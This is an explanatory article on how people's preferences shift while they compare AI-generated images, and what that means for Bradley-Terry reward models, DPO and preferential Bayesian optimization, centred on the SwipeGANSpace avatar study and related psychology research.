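# How preferences shift while people compare generated images, and what this means for learning from human feedback

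## How a system learns which images a person prefers

A system that generates images can learn what a person wants from a series of choices between two pictures. For example, someone who wants an avatar of a lawyer sees two generated faces and picks the one she likes better. The system then generates another face, and she chooses again. After a few dozen choices, she stops at a face that suits her, without having described it in words or adjusted any settings. This example is based on *SwipeGANSpace* (Nakashima, Yang and Baba, 2024), in which users compared each new face with the one before it.

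Companies and researchers also collect answers of this kind from thousands of people and use them to train image generators and chatbots. Most methods that learn from such answers assume that a person wants the same thing at the last choice as at the first. But the avatar designer might start out wanting a stern man in his fifties and, thirty faces later, want a younger woman with glasses. The effect of her early answers then depends on how the method estimates her preferences from her choices.

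### From choices to scores

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two options and chooses the one they prefer. Few people can say numerically how much worse one face is than another, but most can say which they like better. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for basing the image search in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* on choices instead of ratings.

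To predict choices she has not made yet, a method assumes that the person attaches a score to every image she could see. This score is her latent utility: "utility" is the economist's word for how much someone values an option, and it is latent because nobody observes it, only the choices that reveal it. A rule then has to connect scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between the two utilities:

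P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Suppose face A scores 1.386 above face B. Then exp(−1.386) is 0.25, and the chance that she chooses A is 1/1.25, or 80%. With a gap of zero the chance is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95%. Adding ten points to every face's score would not change any prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers as probable as possible. A program does this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each answer. If the model gave A an 80% chance, the penalty is 0.22 if she chose A and 1.61 if she chose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences in score, and advises treating the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a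 complex feedback process.

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in the model, a choice depends only on the quality of each image taken separately, with no interaction between the two. Under this simplification, neither the face next to it nor the faces she saw ten choices earlier affect a face's score.

### Searching within one session

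The avatar system uses the answers immediately to decide which face to show next. Preferential Bayesian optimization similarly estimates latent utility from comparisons and uses the estimate to pick the next question. González, Dai and colleagues (2017) named the method in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*. They call the comparisons "duels", and the search can learn about the utility function only from their results.

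After every answer, the method updates a statistical model of her utility, usually a Gaussian process, which estimates the utility of every possible face and how uncertain each estimate is. The model can do this even for faces nobody has generated yet because it assumes that similar faces have similar utility. If she has twice preferred a face with glasses, the estimates rise for other faces with glasses, especially those that resemble the ones she chose in other ways too.

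A second rule, the acquisition function, then picks what to show. González and colleagues compare several of these functions. One picks the duel whose odds are most uncertain, which is informative but may mean showing her many faces she dislikes. Another picks the duel expected to improve most on the best face found so far. It tends to be greedy, which in the avatar case would mean repeatedly showing her small variations on faces that have already won. Their preferred compromise is to draw at random one utility function that fits the answers so far, and use the face with the highest utility under that function as the first face of the next duel.

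These systems choose their questions carefully because each user will answer only a limited number. Rajagopalan and colleagues expect to ask each user about 50. Their system lets people pick one or more images from a larger set, so that each answer provides more information. It still assumes that the user has a "satisfaction function" that peaks at one particular image in her mind, and it tries to reach that image before she runs out of patience.

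### Pooling choices from many people

People's choices can also be used after the session ends, to train a reward model. This model learns from the choices to score outputs, and its scores are then used to train or steer a generator. A reward model for images takes a prompt and a picture and returns a number, which serves as the latent utility in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Much of the public data came from sessions similar to the avatar designer's. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which a user typed a prompt, saw two generated images and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and the user chose again, for as long as the prompt stayed the same. They gathered 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users and trained a scoring function, PickScore, on a filtered part of them. PickScore predicted held-out choices with 70.5%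 accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human annotators who did not know what the original user had in mind and 56.8% for random guessing. In training, they gave less weight to examples from frequent prompts so that a few popular prompts would not dominate, but they do not describe weighting choices by when in a session they were made.

The collections have since grown. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a single Bradley-Terry reward model on about five million votes between generated images. Users of the Arena comparison site cast these votes between April 2025 and June 2026. Before training, the researchers removed careless voters and poor prompts. They report no weighting by date, so a vote from the first month counts as much as one from the last.

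There are two common ways to use a trained reward model. The simpler one is to generate several images for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the generator to produce images that the reward model scores highly. The training maximizes the expected score minus a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for moving away from the original generator. Without the penalty, the generator could start producing images unlike any that people had judged, for which the scores are unreliable.

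Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the generator on human choices without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it for language models, and Ban and colleagues cite an adaptation to diffusion models, a widely used type of image generator. It starts from a fact about the RLHF objective: for any set of scores, the best possible generator multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues ran this backwards. If the scores determine the best generator, then a generator also implies a set of scores, and the score of an output is β times the logarithm of how much more probable that output has become, plus a constant. The constant is the same for two outputs of one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts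 one score from the other. What remains is the DPO loss for a single comparison:

Loss = −log σ( β log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − β log(p(l)/p₀(l)) )

Here w is the output the person preferred and l is the one she rejected. For a given prompt, p is the probability of an output under the generator in training, and p₀ is its probability under the frozen original. The ratio p(w)/p₀(w) measures how much more likely the preferred output has become since training began, and p(l)/p₀(l) does the same for the rejected one. The logistic function σ, from the Bradley-Terry formula, turns the difference into the probability of her choice, and −log turns that probability into a penalty.

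β sets the exchange rate between probabilities and scores. Take β = 1 and suppose that training has doubled the probability of the preferred face and halved that of the rejected one. The gap in implied score is then log 2 − log ½, which is 1.386 again, and the generator implies an 80% chance that she prefers w. With β = 0.1 the same change in the generator yields a gap of only 0.14 and a chance of about 53%. To imply 80% at that setting, the first ratio would have to be about a million times the second.

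Each training step raises the probability of the preferred image and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on how wrong the implied scores were. If the generator predicts with 80% confidence that a person will prefer one image, the step gets a weight of 0.2 when the person chooses that image and 0.8 when they choose the other.

### Where the fixed-preference assumption enters

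All of these methods fit a single set of scores to all the answers. They therefore make the fixed-preference assumption, which is that the same latent utility lies behind all of a person's choices, whenever they were made. The fitting multiplies the probabilities of the separate answers together (or adds up their penalties) with no term for when each answer came, so reordering the answers does not change the best-fitting scores.

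Suppose the same two faces come up ten times during the avatar session, and the designer picks A eight times and B twice. The best-fitting gap is 1.386, because at that gap eight pushes of 0.2 towards A balance two pushes of 0.8 towards B. The result is the same whether she picked B third and seventh or in the last two comparisons, although a friend watching her would interpret those two sequences very differently.

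Because the utility is fixed, only the random part of the model can account for an answer that contradicts earlier ones. The search methods include this part explicitly. In *PABBO* (2025), a preferential search method, each image has a utility u that stays the same throughout, and the person chooses A whenever u(A) plus a random error exceeds u(B) plus another random error. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, use a similar model for people comparing the results of engineering and web experiments, and the size of the error can be estimated from the same answers as the utility. If a user changes her mind halfway through, the fitted model could therefore represent her as having constant tastes but answering erratically.

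Ou, Mayer and colleagues criticize preferential Bayesian optimization in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, written in 2022 and published in October 2026. They write that people may change their objective during a search, but the method assumes one fixed choice function that it can learn. They add that modellers often treat a reversed choice as noise without considering it from the person's perspective. Both points come from their review of earlier methods, which precedes their experiment on interfaces for collecting answers.

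Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of reward models and DPO for language models in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. Both approaches assume that the reward is constant over time, so real changes in preference "appear as label noise" in the data. The changes they consider include both a person changing her mind and a change in who is answering. The two are easy to confuse in a pooled dataset, because the average vote can shift between April and the following June even if no individual voter's preferences change.

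Pooling also assumes that one scoring function fits everybody. Personalized reward models drop this assumption but still treat each person's preferences as fixed over time. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores generated images on 50 visual dimensions and gives each user their own weights. Its model predicts about 77% of held-out choices by real users, but it fits one set of weights to a user's whole history of choices. If the avatar designer stopped caring about glasses last month, the weights would average over the choices made before and after that change.

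### Three causes of a reversed answer

Suppose that early in the session the avatar designer chooses face A, the stern older man, over face B, the younger woman with glasses. Twenty choices later, she sees the same pair and chooses B.

She may still prefer A. She may have been tired, clicked on the wrong side, or found it hard to decide. Choice noise is this kind of random inconsistency in answers while the underlying preference stays the same. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a utility gap of 1.386 in favour of A gives her a one in five chance of choosing B. That chance is higher when the two faces are closer in utility.

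Or she may have come to prefer B. Preference drift is a change over time in what a person prefers, as distinct from random error in her answers, and it can be gradual. As she looks at more faces, the gap might fall from 1.386 (an 80% chance of choosing A) to 0.69 (67%), then to zero (50%) and finally to −1.386 (20%). When the gap is zero, her answers about this pair look the same as those of someone who has never preferred either image.

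A sudden shift is preference drift that happens within one or a few comparisons, for example after a very different image appears. She has spent fourteen choices refining images of older men when the system generates a young woman, and she realises that this is closer to the lawyer she wants. The gap changes from 1.386 to −1.386. Her earlier answers were accurate when she gave them. As in the other two cases, the system records only that she once chose A over B and later chose B over A.

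## The image-generation study in which users changed their minds

The lawyer avatar in the previous examples comes from a University of Tokyo experiment in which some participants reported that their preferences changed while they were choosing. Nakashima and colleagues built the system, SwipeGANSpace, to help people reach a face they like in few choices, not to study changing preferences. Their evidence for these changes is comments that participants wrote after using the system, but such evidence from real people comparing pairs of generated images is rare. What the comments can show depends partly on how the system picked faces, because its design can make a person with steady tastes appear to change direction.

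### From a swipe to a new face

The faces come from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. The study used a version trained on more than 70,000 photographs of human faces. To make a face, StyleGAN draws a list of random numbers, converts it into a second list of 512 numbers that encodes the picture's style, and turns that second list into an image. Each list of 512 numbers is a point in the generator's latent space, so a search for a face is carried out in that space.

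One choice between two faces gives very little information about where the best point lies in a 512-dimensional space, so Nakashima and colleagues first reduce the number of dimensions. They sample many random points and apply principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which the points vary most. An earlier project, GANSpace, had found that some of these directions in StyleGAN's latent space strongly affect how an image looks. The system keeps only the first few directions, say 4 or 16, and describes each face by its position along them. It converts these positions back into 512 numbers before generating the image.

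The researchers give age and glasses as examples of directions. In practice, a direction doesn't have to match any single feature that people have a word for, and one participant complained that everything except the glasses kept changing.

Even 16 directions are a lot for preferential Bayesian optimization, so the system changes one at a time. Each direction has its own Bayesian optimizer. When the system varies age, for example, the age optimizer proposes a new value, and every other direction stays at the best value its own optimizer has found so far.

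The system must also decide which direction to vary next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide his plays between the machine that has paid best and the ones he has hardly tried. The system uses a common solution, the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which gives each direction i a score:

U(i) = r̂(i) + √(α log t / N(i))

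Here t is the number of the current round, N(i) is how many times the system has varied direction i, and α is a constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. The reward for a round is 1 if the user prefers the new face and 0 if she prefers the previous one. The first term, r̂(i), is the average reward from varying direction i, which is the share of those rounds in which the user preferred the new face. The second term is a bonus for directions that the system has rarely tried. The system next varies the direction with the highest score.

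Suppose that by round 20 the system has varied age ten times, and the new face won five times. Age has an average of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.39, for a total of 0.89. If the system has varied glasses only twice, and the new face won once, the average is also 0.5, but the bonus is 0.87. The total is then 1.37, so the system varies glasses next.

The screen shows one face at a time, as in a dating app. The user swipes right if she prefers this face and left if she preferred the previous one. The next face is then compared with the one now on the screen, even if she has just rejected it. In Pick-a-Pic, by contrast, the preferred image stayed for the next comparison. Nakashima and colleagues chose their design because a phone screen has room for only one image, so they consider it natural to compare each face with the one before it.

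### A simulated user with a fixed target

Before involving people, the researchers ran a simulation to see whether the system could find a face when the answers were perfectly stable. They picked ten target faces at random from the search space. An artificial user then compared each new face with the previous one and always chose whichever was closer to the target. They measured closeness with FaceNet, a face-recognition network that converts each face into a list of numbers, by calculating how similar a face's list was to the target's.

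The study compared the full system, BanditBO, with SimpleBO, a version without the bandit rule. The two did not differ significantly with four directions. BanditBO approached the target more efficiently with eight, and its advantage was larger with 16.

The artificial user's choices had no noise and its preferences did not drift, so the simulation supports only the claim about efficiency. The researchers report no run in which the target moved halfway through, which would have taken little extra work and shown how the system responds to a sudden shift.

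### Fourteen people and six avatars

The user study had 14 participants, 13 men and one woman, aged 18 to 27. Each designed six avatars: a lawyer, a teacher, a sports instructor, a receptionist, a library worker and a childcare worker. They worked on PCs instead of phones and could compare at most 50 images per avatar. Before designing each avatar, they imagined the face they wanted and described it in a questionnaire. The researchers asked them to judge only the faces and told them the result did not have to match the description.

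The study compared three methods, BanditBO, SimpleBO and Random, the last of which picks faces from the search space without using participants' answers. Each method ran with two different numbers of directions, making six conditions. Every participant went through all six, with a different occupation for each. After each avatar, participants answered four questions on a seven-point scale: whether they had reached the preferred image efficiently, whether the images had gradually changed towards what they preferred, whether comparing was easy, and whether they were satisfied with the final image. They also wrote free comments after each avatar and at the end.

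The paper is inconsistent about how many directions the user study tested. The description of the setup gives 4 and 16, but the efficiency results are for 4 and 8, and a later passage on the variety of the faces mentions 8 and 16 together. The 8 may be a slip, since it was one of the settings in the simulation, but it is unclear which larger setting some of the results belong to.

BanditBO's median efficiency rating was two points higher than the other methods' with four directions and one point higher in the larger condition. With four directions, it also tended to need the fewest comparisons, and participants were more likely to be satisfied with the final face. But its faces were often so similar that participants found it hard to choose between them, and they took longer over each choice than they did with Random.

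These results come from 14 ratings per condition, and Nakashima and colleagues report no significance tests for them. Results also varied by occupation. For example, participants reached a satisfactory image of a teacher more efficiently than one of a librarian. The researchers suspect that strong preconceptions about some jobs affected the results. In the descriptions they wrote beforehand, at least 13 of the 14 participants (more than 92%) wanted a female receptionist and a female childcare worker, and over 75% wanted a lawyer aged 40 to 49.

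### The comments about changing preferences

The argument that preferences changed rests mainly on two comments. One of them, taken at face value, describes a sudden shift. The participant wrote that the system often produced faces clearly unlike what the user had imagined, and that seeing a completely different one "sparked a sort of inspiration in changing my preferences".

Another participant preferred to make male avatars, but women appeared several times during the process. The participant said this "changed my preferences a little" and reported that, with further repetition, the preference went back to men.

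Some participants were also satisfied with a final image that was, as one put it, "different from my initial image". Nakashima and colleagues quote this remark when discussing the variety of the generated faces, not as evidence of changed preferences. "Initial image" probably means the face the participant had described in advance, because they quote the remark alongside another about that description, but it could also mean the first face on the screen.

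The researchers describe their finding more cautiously in the discussion than in the introduction. In the discussion, they write that the comments suggest that preferences change during image comparison, but in the introduction they say they "observed a gradual shift in user preferences". In the two main comments, one participant reported a sudden inspiration and the other reported a small change that later reversed, so neither describes a steady, gradual shift.

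The comments are more convincing because participants seem to have volunteered them; none of the four rating questions asked whether they had changed their minds. However, participants already knew from the instructions that the result need not match the description, so a change was acceptable. The researchers also do not report how many of the 14 wrote something similar, or which method and occupation the two main comments referred to. If the surprising face appeared under Random, for example, the bandit rule played no part in it.

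### Whether the comments show preference drift

Being pleased with an unexpected face is compatible with the fixed-preference assumption, because a person's latent utility also covers faces she has never seen or imagined. A participant who describes a stern man of fifty and ends up happy with a young woman may have chosen the same face at the start if she had seen it. Nakashima and colleagues recommend their system to people who have no clear idea of what they want. Such people's initial descriptions are a poor record of their preferences, so a final image that differs from the description is weak evidence of drift.

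Better evidence would be people reversing their answers more often than choice noise would produce. The study cannot provide this because nobody answered the same comparison twice, so the researchers also could not estimate how inconsistent people were to begin with. People were probably quite inconsistent in some conditions, since a choice between two nearly identical faces is close to random, and participants complained about such comparisons. The researchers also did not calculate drift in any other way, such as by fitting separate utilities to the first and second halves of a session.

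The researchers did have a starting point in the written descriptions. They analysed these by occupation but report no comparison between what each person asked for and the face that person finally accepted. They could have counted, for instance, how many of those who wanted a female receptionist ended with a male one. Even this count would have missed the participant who moved towards women and then back to men, since that person ended where they began. Detecting such a change requires measuring preferences during the session as well as before and after it.

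The interface may also explain some changes of direction, because users had to choose one of the two faces even when they liked neither. One participant, who would have liked to reject both, wrote that being forced to choose "led me in a completely different path". In such a case, the system steers later faces in a new direction based on a choice that did not reflect what the user wanted.

An experiment by Ou and colleagues suggests how people answer when an interface lacks an option they need. Their 360 participants used one of six interfaces to give feedback on summaries of news articles or on the colours of photographs. All six included an "I don't know" answer. In the text task, people who had to rank several summaries without ties used "I don't know" significantly more often than people who could rank two summaries as equal. Some people who had no preference seem to have used it to avoid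 inventing one. The avatar designers had neither a tie nor an "I don't know" button, so those with no preference had to pick a face anyway. Ou and colleagues recommend offering both options. They excluded ties and "I don't know" answers from the data for their preference-based optimizers instead of replacing them with random choices. Their evidence comes from text and edited photographs, but the problem does not depend on what the pictures show.

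Comparison with rejected faces can do something stranger and make a completely fixed preference look like a changing one. Suppose the designer of the lawyer avatar gives a man of fifty without glasses a utility of 3, the same man with glasses a utility of 2, and a man of twenty without glasses a utility of 0. Assume that these values never change and that she makes no errors. The session might go like this:

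1. The screen shows the man of fifty without glasses. The system varies age and shows the man of twenty. She rejects him, and age earns a payout of 0.
2. The system now varies glasses. It returns age to its best known value, so the new face is the man of fifty with glasses. It competes with the man of twenty, because he was on the screen last. She chooses the man of fifty, and glasses earn a payout of 1.
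3. The system varies glasses again and shows the man of fifty without them. She prefers this face to the one with glasses.

In the second round she chose a face with glasses over one without, and in the third she did the opposite. If the optimizer for glasses learns only about its own direction, as the design implies, it now has two contradictory answers, even though her taste has not changed. She accepted the glasses in the second round because she liked the man of twenty less. This can happen whenever a rejected face is kept as the comparison, because the next face may differ from it in two directions at once.

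Participants noticed the effect. One was irritated when a face they had not chosen was used for the next comparison, because the process seemed to move away from the image they wanted. Others asked for the winning face to stay. The pairwise optimizer in the study by Ou and colleagues is closer to what they asked for, since every comparison includes the best option found so far.

These features of the interface explain a change in the faces, or an odd sequence of choices, better than they explain a participant's own report of being inspired. That participant named a particular cause, the appearance of a very different face, which makes it less likely that they merely inferred a change in taste from looking back at a varied session. The comment is reasonable evidence that at least one person felt their preference change. The comment about male avatars is harder to interpret. The participant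 wrote of "repeating the process of creation", which could mean further rounds on one avatar or the avatars that came after it. If it meant later avatars, the occupation had changed too, and a person can consistently want a female receptionist and a male lawyer.

### Whether the system follows a user who changes

Nakashima and colleagues also claim that their method responds to changes in preference. They argue that the bandit rule keeps re-estimating how much each direction matters to the user, and so produces new images that fit what she wants now. This argument has some merit, because a direction's average reward falls when its new faces start to lose, and the bonus ensures that the system eventually returns to directions it has neglected.

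The average counts every past answer equally, however, so a long record of wins takes a long time to undo. For example, after 20 rounds the system might have varied age 15 times with 12 wins, and glasses five times with one win. The user then stops caring about age and starts caring about glasses, so every further change to age loses. The formula still favours age for the next nine faces. If she had changed her mind after 40 rounds instead, with the same proportions of wins, glasses would overtake age only after 23 rejected faces, and the session would have reached its limit of 50 images before then. The delay could be longer in the real system, where a new face sometimes wins merely because the alternative is one she has already rejected.

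Research on bandit problems addressed this weakness long before the Tokyo study. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, considered slot machines whose payouts stay constant for a while and then change abruptly at times the gambler does not know. They measured a rule by its regret, the expected reward it loses compared with a player who always knows which machine is currently best. When payouts never change, the standard UCB rule's regret over T plays grows only as fast as the logarithm of T. But they proved that any rule that achieves this under constant payouts can have a regret of at least the order of T/log T when payouts do change, which is almost proportional to the number of plays. The proof concerns long runs and unfavourable cases, so it does not predict how many faces an avatar designer would waste in 50 rounds. It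 does show that a UCB rule does not necessarily adapt to change just because it keeps updating.

The rule's behaviour is also hard to read as a response to preference drift because the rewards in the avatar system change even when the user's preference is fixed. If the face is far too young at the start of a session, many changes to age will improve it. Once the age is right, nearly every change to it makes the face worse, so the reward for age drops and the system rightly moves on to another direction. Participants may well feel that the system is following their wishes, but they would see the same thing if their ideal face never changed. BanditBO's better ratings on whether images gradually changed towards the preferred ones therefore do not show that it can follow a moving preference.

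The bandit rule also handles only part of the problem, because it decides which direction to vary, such as age, and leaves the choice between older and younger to that direction's optimizer. If the designer comes to prefer younger faces, age may matter to her as much as before, so the age optimizer has to detect the change. For this, the system uses a preference model from BoTorch, an open-source library from Meta. The model takes a list of items and a list of pairs recording which item the user preferred. It has no input for when each choice was made and no setting that gives earlier choices less weight, so an early preference for older men counts as much as a later preference for younger women.

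The old preference then also affects every other search. While the system varies glasses, it keeps age at the best value its optimizer has found, so a designer who has just decided she wants a younger lawyer will keep seeing glasses on older ones. Participants' comments are consistent with this tendency to return. Two praised BanditBO for trying something very different and then coming back to the original for fine-tuning. Another, writing about the more efficient sessions in general, felt that the first selected image had almost determined everything after it and that the search had settled into a "locally optimal image". Coming back is useful to someone who was only looking around, but someone who has changed her mind would want the system to stay with the new kind of face.

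Nakashima and colleagues acknowledge some of this by proposing that future versions give recent rewards more weight, so that the system responds more to recent preferences. The version they tested can adjust to a new preference if the user keeps choosing for long enough. They did not measure how long that takes, and neither the simulation nor the user study included a change in preference that the system had to follow.

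### Related observations in later work

*IdeaBlocks* (2025), a study of tools for graphic design, also found that users of image generators revise their aims, though in a different kind of task. Participants explored ideas by writing prompts, and all of them repeatedly rewrote their prompts after seeing the results. The study describes users' intentions as evolving in response to the images. One participant asked for a drawing of a soft cloud and was glad to discover the range of drawing styles that came back, which resembles the inspiration in the avatar study. But a new prompt may also be a second attempt to get the same picture, because participants had to put what they saw and liked into words, and changing one part of a prompt often altered parts of the image they had wanted to keep.

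Few studies follow preferences over a whole session. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, Yan and Cheng (2026) reviewed research on adapting diffusion models to what people want. They found that human evaluations often consist of one-time ratings or choices between finished images, and that studies do not consistently examine how users' intentions change. They consider it plausible that earlier images influence later preferences, but their review includes no new experiment.

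Newer choice-based systems have not filled the gap. In experiments by Rajagopalan and colleagues, a person picked the target image in advance, and 30 other volunteers judged which method had come closest to it. This is a sensible way to measure whether a system can reach a known goal, but it rules out the kind of event the avatar designers described, because a participant who saw something better along the way would still have been working towards the original target.

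## Why judgements change as people see and choose images

Several processes could explain the changed preferences that the avatar designers reported. The picture a person has just seen can affect her judgement of the next one, and choosing a picture can make her like it more. She may also form a preference only when someone asks her to compare two images, or discover that the system can produce something she had not imagined. Psychologists have studied most of these processes with photographs, paintings and faces, but few studies have used AI-generated images. The processes work at different speeds, which affects whether they could produce gradual drift or a sudden shift.

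### The previous image affects the next judgement

When people judge a series of things, each judgement tends to depend a little on the item before it. In assimilation, the judgement moves towards the previous one, so an ordinary picture seems better after a good one. The opposite effect, called contrast, moves the judgement away from the previous one, so the same ordinary picture seems worse.

Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, looked for these effects in artistic photographs, mostly of scenery. Twelve students first rated 150 photographs, and the researchers used the ratings to pick 30 liked, 30 disliked and 30 neutral ones. In Experiment 1, another 16 people rated these one at a time on a scale from −3 to 3. A liked or disliked photograph always came before a neutral one. Each neutral photograph appeared once after a liked photograph and once after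 a disliked one, so the picture itself could not explain a difference between its two ratings.

The results showed assimilation. On a scale where each person's average rating is zero and one unit is a standard deviation, neutral photographs averaged +0.07 after liked photographs and −0.07 after disliked ones, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. The difference was somewhat larger for photographs of young women's faces, which averaged +0.11 and −0.11. When people could only answer "prefer" or "do not prefer", they chose "prefer" 51% of the time after a liked photograph and 49% of the time after a disliked one. No neutral photograph was rated straight after another neutral one, so it is unclear whether the liked photographs raised the ratings, the disliked ones lowered them, or both.

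A simpler explanation is that people tend to press the same key again, or one close to it. To test this, Chang and colleagues had 24 new participants look at the first photograph without rating it. They watched for a red dot and pressed a key only if one appeared. A masking pattern then covered the screen for half a second before the neutral photograph appeared for rating. The difference was about the same as in Experiment 1, though only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The researchers conclude that the first photograph has an effect even when there is no response to repeat.

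Other experiments suggest that previous answers matter more than previous pictures. Chang and colleagues discuss a study by Pegors and colleagues in which people alternated between rating how attractive a face was and how dark its hair was. Ratings moved towards the previous response but away from the previous face. Gallagher and Benton (2024), in *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response*, found the same pattern when people judged orientation, which does not involve liking. Some of the assimilation in a series of ratings may therefore come from habits of answering rather than changes in preference.

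Assimilation also depends on what the two pictures have in common. Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg (2016), in the *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, describe an experiment that showed people male and female faces briefly in random order. People found a face more attractive after seeing an attractive one, but only if both were the same sex. The effect was present when faces appeared for just 56 milliseconds, grew with display time up to 250 milliseconds, and then levelled off.

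In *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, Kramer, Jones and Sharma (2013) found a weaker version of this pattern. White European students rated photographs of White and Chinese faces. The average correlation between each rating and the one before it was 0.22 when consecutive faces were of the same sex and 0.11 when they were not. The sex of the previous face made a significant difference only for White faces. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the students saw the Chinese faces mainly as belonging to another race and paid less attention to their sex.

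These results fit the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler's proposal that perceived similarity determines the direction of the effect. Judgements assimilate when people focus on what two things have in common, and contrast when they focus on the differences. Kramer and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges scored a series of gymnasts. The scores showed assimilation when the judges believed the gymnasts came from the same country, and contrast when they believed the countries differed.

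If the proposal is right, a very different image should produce contrast. Suppose the designer of the lawyer avatar has been looking at older men when a young woman appears. The woman should seem worse than she otherwise would if the designer liked the last man, and better if he was a poor candidate. However, *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments*, a study of medical images, summarises research that predicts no effect here, because one image influences judgements of the next when the two are moderately similar but not when they are extremely different. None of these experiments tested the prediction on generated images.

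The effect is also short-lived. Kramer and colleagues checked the three preceding faces and found a sizeable effect only for the most recent one. In *Love at second sight*, 16 women judged faces as attractive or not, as on a dating site, and the face two places back also had a significant effect. An influence that fades after one or two images could cause an odd answer or a brief apparent shift in preference, but it would not keep a designer choosing images of young women for the rest of a session.

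Alais and colleagues note that sustained exposure to one stimulus pushes later judgements away from it, the opposite of what they found with briefly shown faces. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing distorted faces changed which faces people found most attractive. Seeing thirty similar older men might therefore gradually shift a designer's sense of what looks normal, although nobody has tested this in an avatar session.

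It is uncertain how far results from single ratings apply to pairwise comparisons. If a beautiful face makes both faces in the next pair more appealing by the same amount, the gap between their utilities stays the same, and so does the chance of choosing each. In the avatar system, however, the user compares each new face with the previous one. Suppose the previous face has a utility 1.386 higher than the new one, so the user prefers it 80% of the time. If assimilation halves the gap, that chance falls to 67%. If contrast increases the gap by half, it rises to 89%. Under a method that assumes fixed utilities, the user's answers would therefore look more erratic with assimilation and more consistent with contrast. Contrast seems more likely here, because Chang and colleagues expect assimilation only when people do not need to compare the current image with the previous one.

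Belchev, Bodner and Fawcett (2018), in *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings*, tested contrast directly in pairwise comparisons. Across two experiments, 704 students each chose the more beautiful of two abstract paintings that had split people almost evenly in pilot tests. After six other comparisons, each student saw the same pair again.

The researchers designed the comparisons in between to reverse the first choice. The painting the student had chosen appeared twice beside a more beautiful one, and the painting she had rejected appeared twice beside an uglier one. In the control condition, all six comparisons used other paintings. Students reversed their choices more often than in the control condition, but only if they had picked the more beautiful paintings in the comparisons in between, as the researchers intended.

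This is some of the best evidence that when people see the same comparison twice, the choices they make in between can change their answer. It also suggests that the influence can last for several comparisons, longer than in the rating experiments. But contrast may not be the only cause. When the procedure worked, the student had rejected her original favourite twice and chosen its rival twice. If choosing something makes people like it more, those choices could have caused the reversal without any contrast between the paintings.

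### Choosing an image can make people like it more

Since the 1950s, psychologists have used the free-choice experiment to test whether choosing an item changes how much a person likes it. A participant rates a set of items, such as posters or music albums, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. Typically, the chosen item's rating goes up and the rejected item's rating goes down.

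There are two common explanations for why choosing between items can change how much people like them. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable about giving up the good features of the item they rejected and accepting the bad features of the one they chose, and they reduce this discomfort by revising their opinions. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they like partly by observing what they choose, so their preferences can change without any discomfort.

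In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the experiment can show this pattern even when nobody's preferences change. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) explains the problem and reviews attempts to solve it. The problem arises because ratings are imprecise, so people rarely like two items with the same rating exactly equally.

Suppose the avatar designer's true liking is always 6 out of 10 for face A and 8 for face B. Each of her ratings is equally likely to be exact, one point too high or one point too low. In the first round she happens to rate both faces 7, so the experimenter treats them as equal and asks her to choose. She picks B, which she does like more. When she rates the faces again, the errors are new, and on average she will give A 6 and B 8. On average, then, the chosen face gains a point and the rejected face loses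 one, although her liking for both has not changed.

Izuma and Murayama simulated participants whose true preferences never changed. Their preference for chosen items over rejected ones still appeared to grow. The apparent change was larger after difficult choices than after easy ones, a pattern that researchers had taken as support for dissonance theory.

One solution is to add a control condition in which people rate everything twice and choose only afterwards. If ratings of the items they later choose have already risen between the two rounds, the choice cannot have caused the rise. Chen and Risen found such gains. Researchers can then measure how much larger the change is when the choice comes between the ratings. Izuma and Murayama combined four estimates from studies that dealt with the problem properly and found an average standardized effect of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier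 analysis of conventional studies. Choosing seems to change liking, but by much less than psychologists had believed.

Another solution is to make sure that the choice reveals nothing about the person's preferences. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* (Nakamura and Kawabata, 2013) did this with 240 hairless faces made with computer software, though not a modern AI generator. Twenty people rated the faces from 1 to 8. The researchers then told them that two faces would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and that they should use their intuition to pick the one they preferred.

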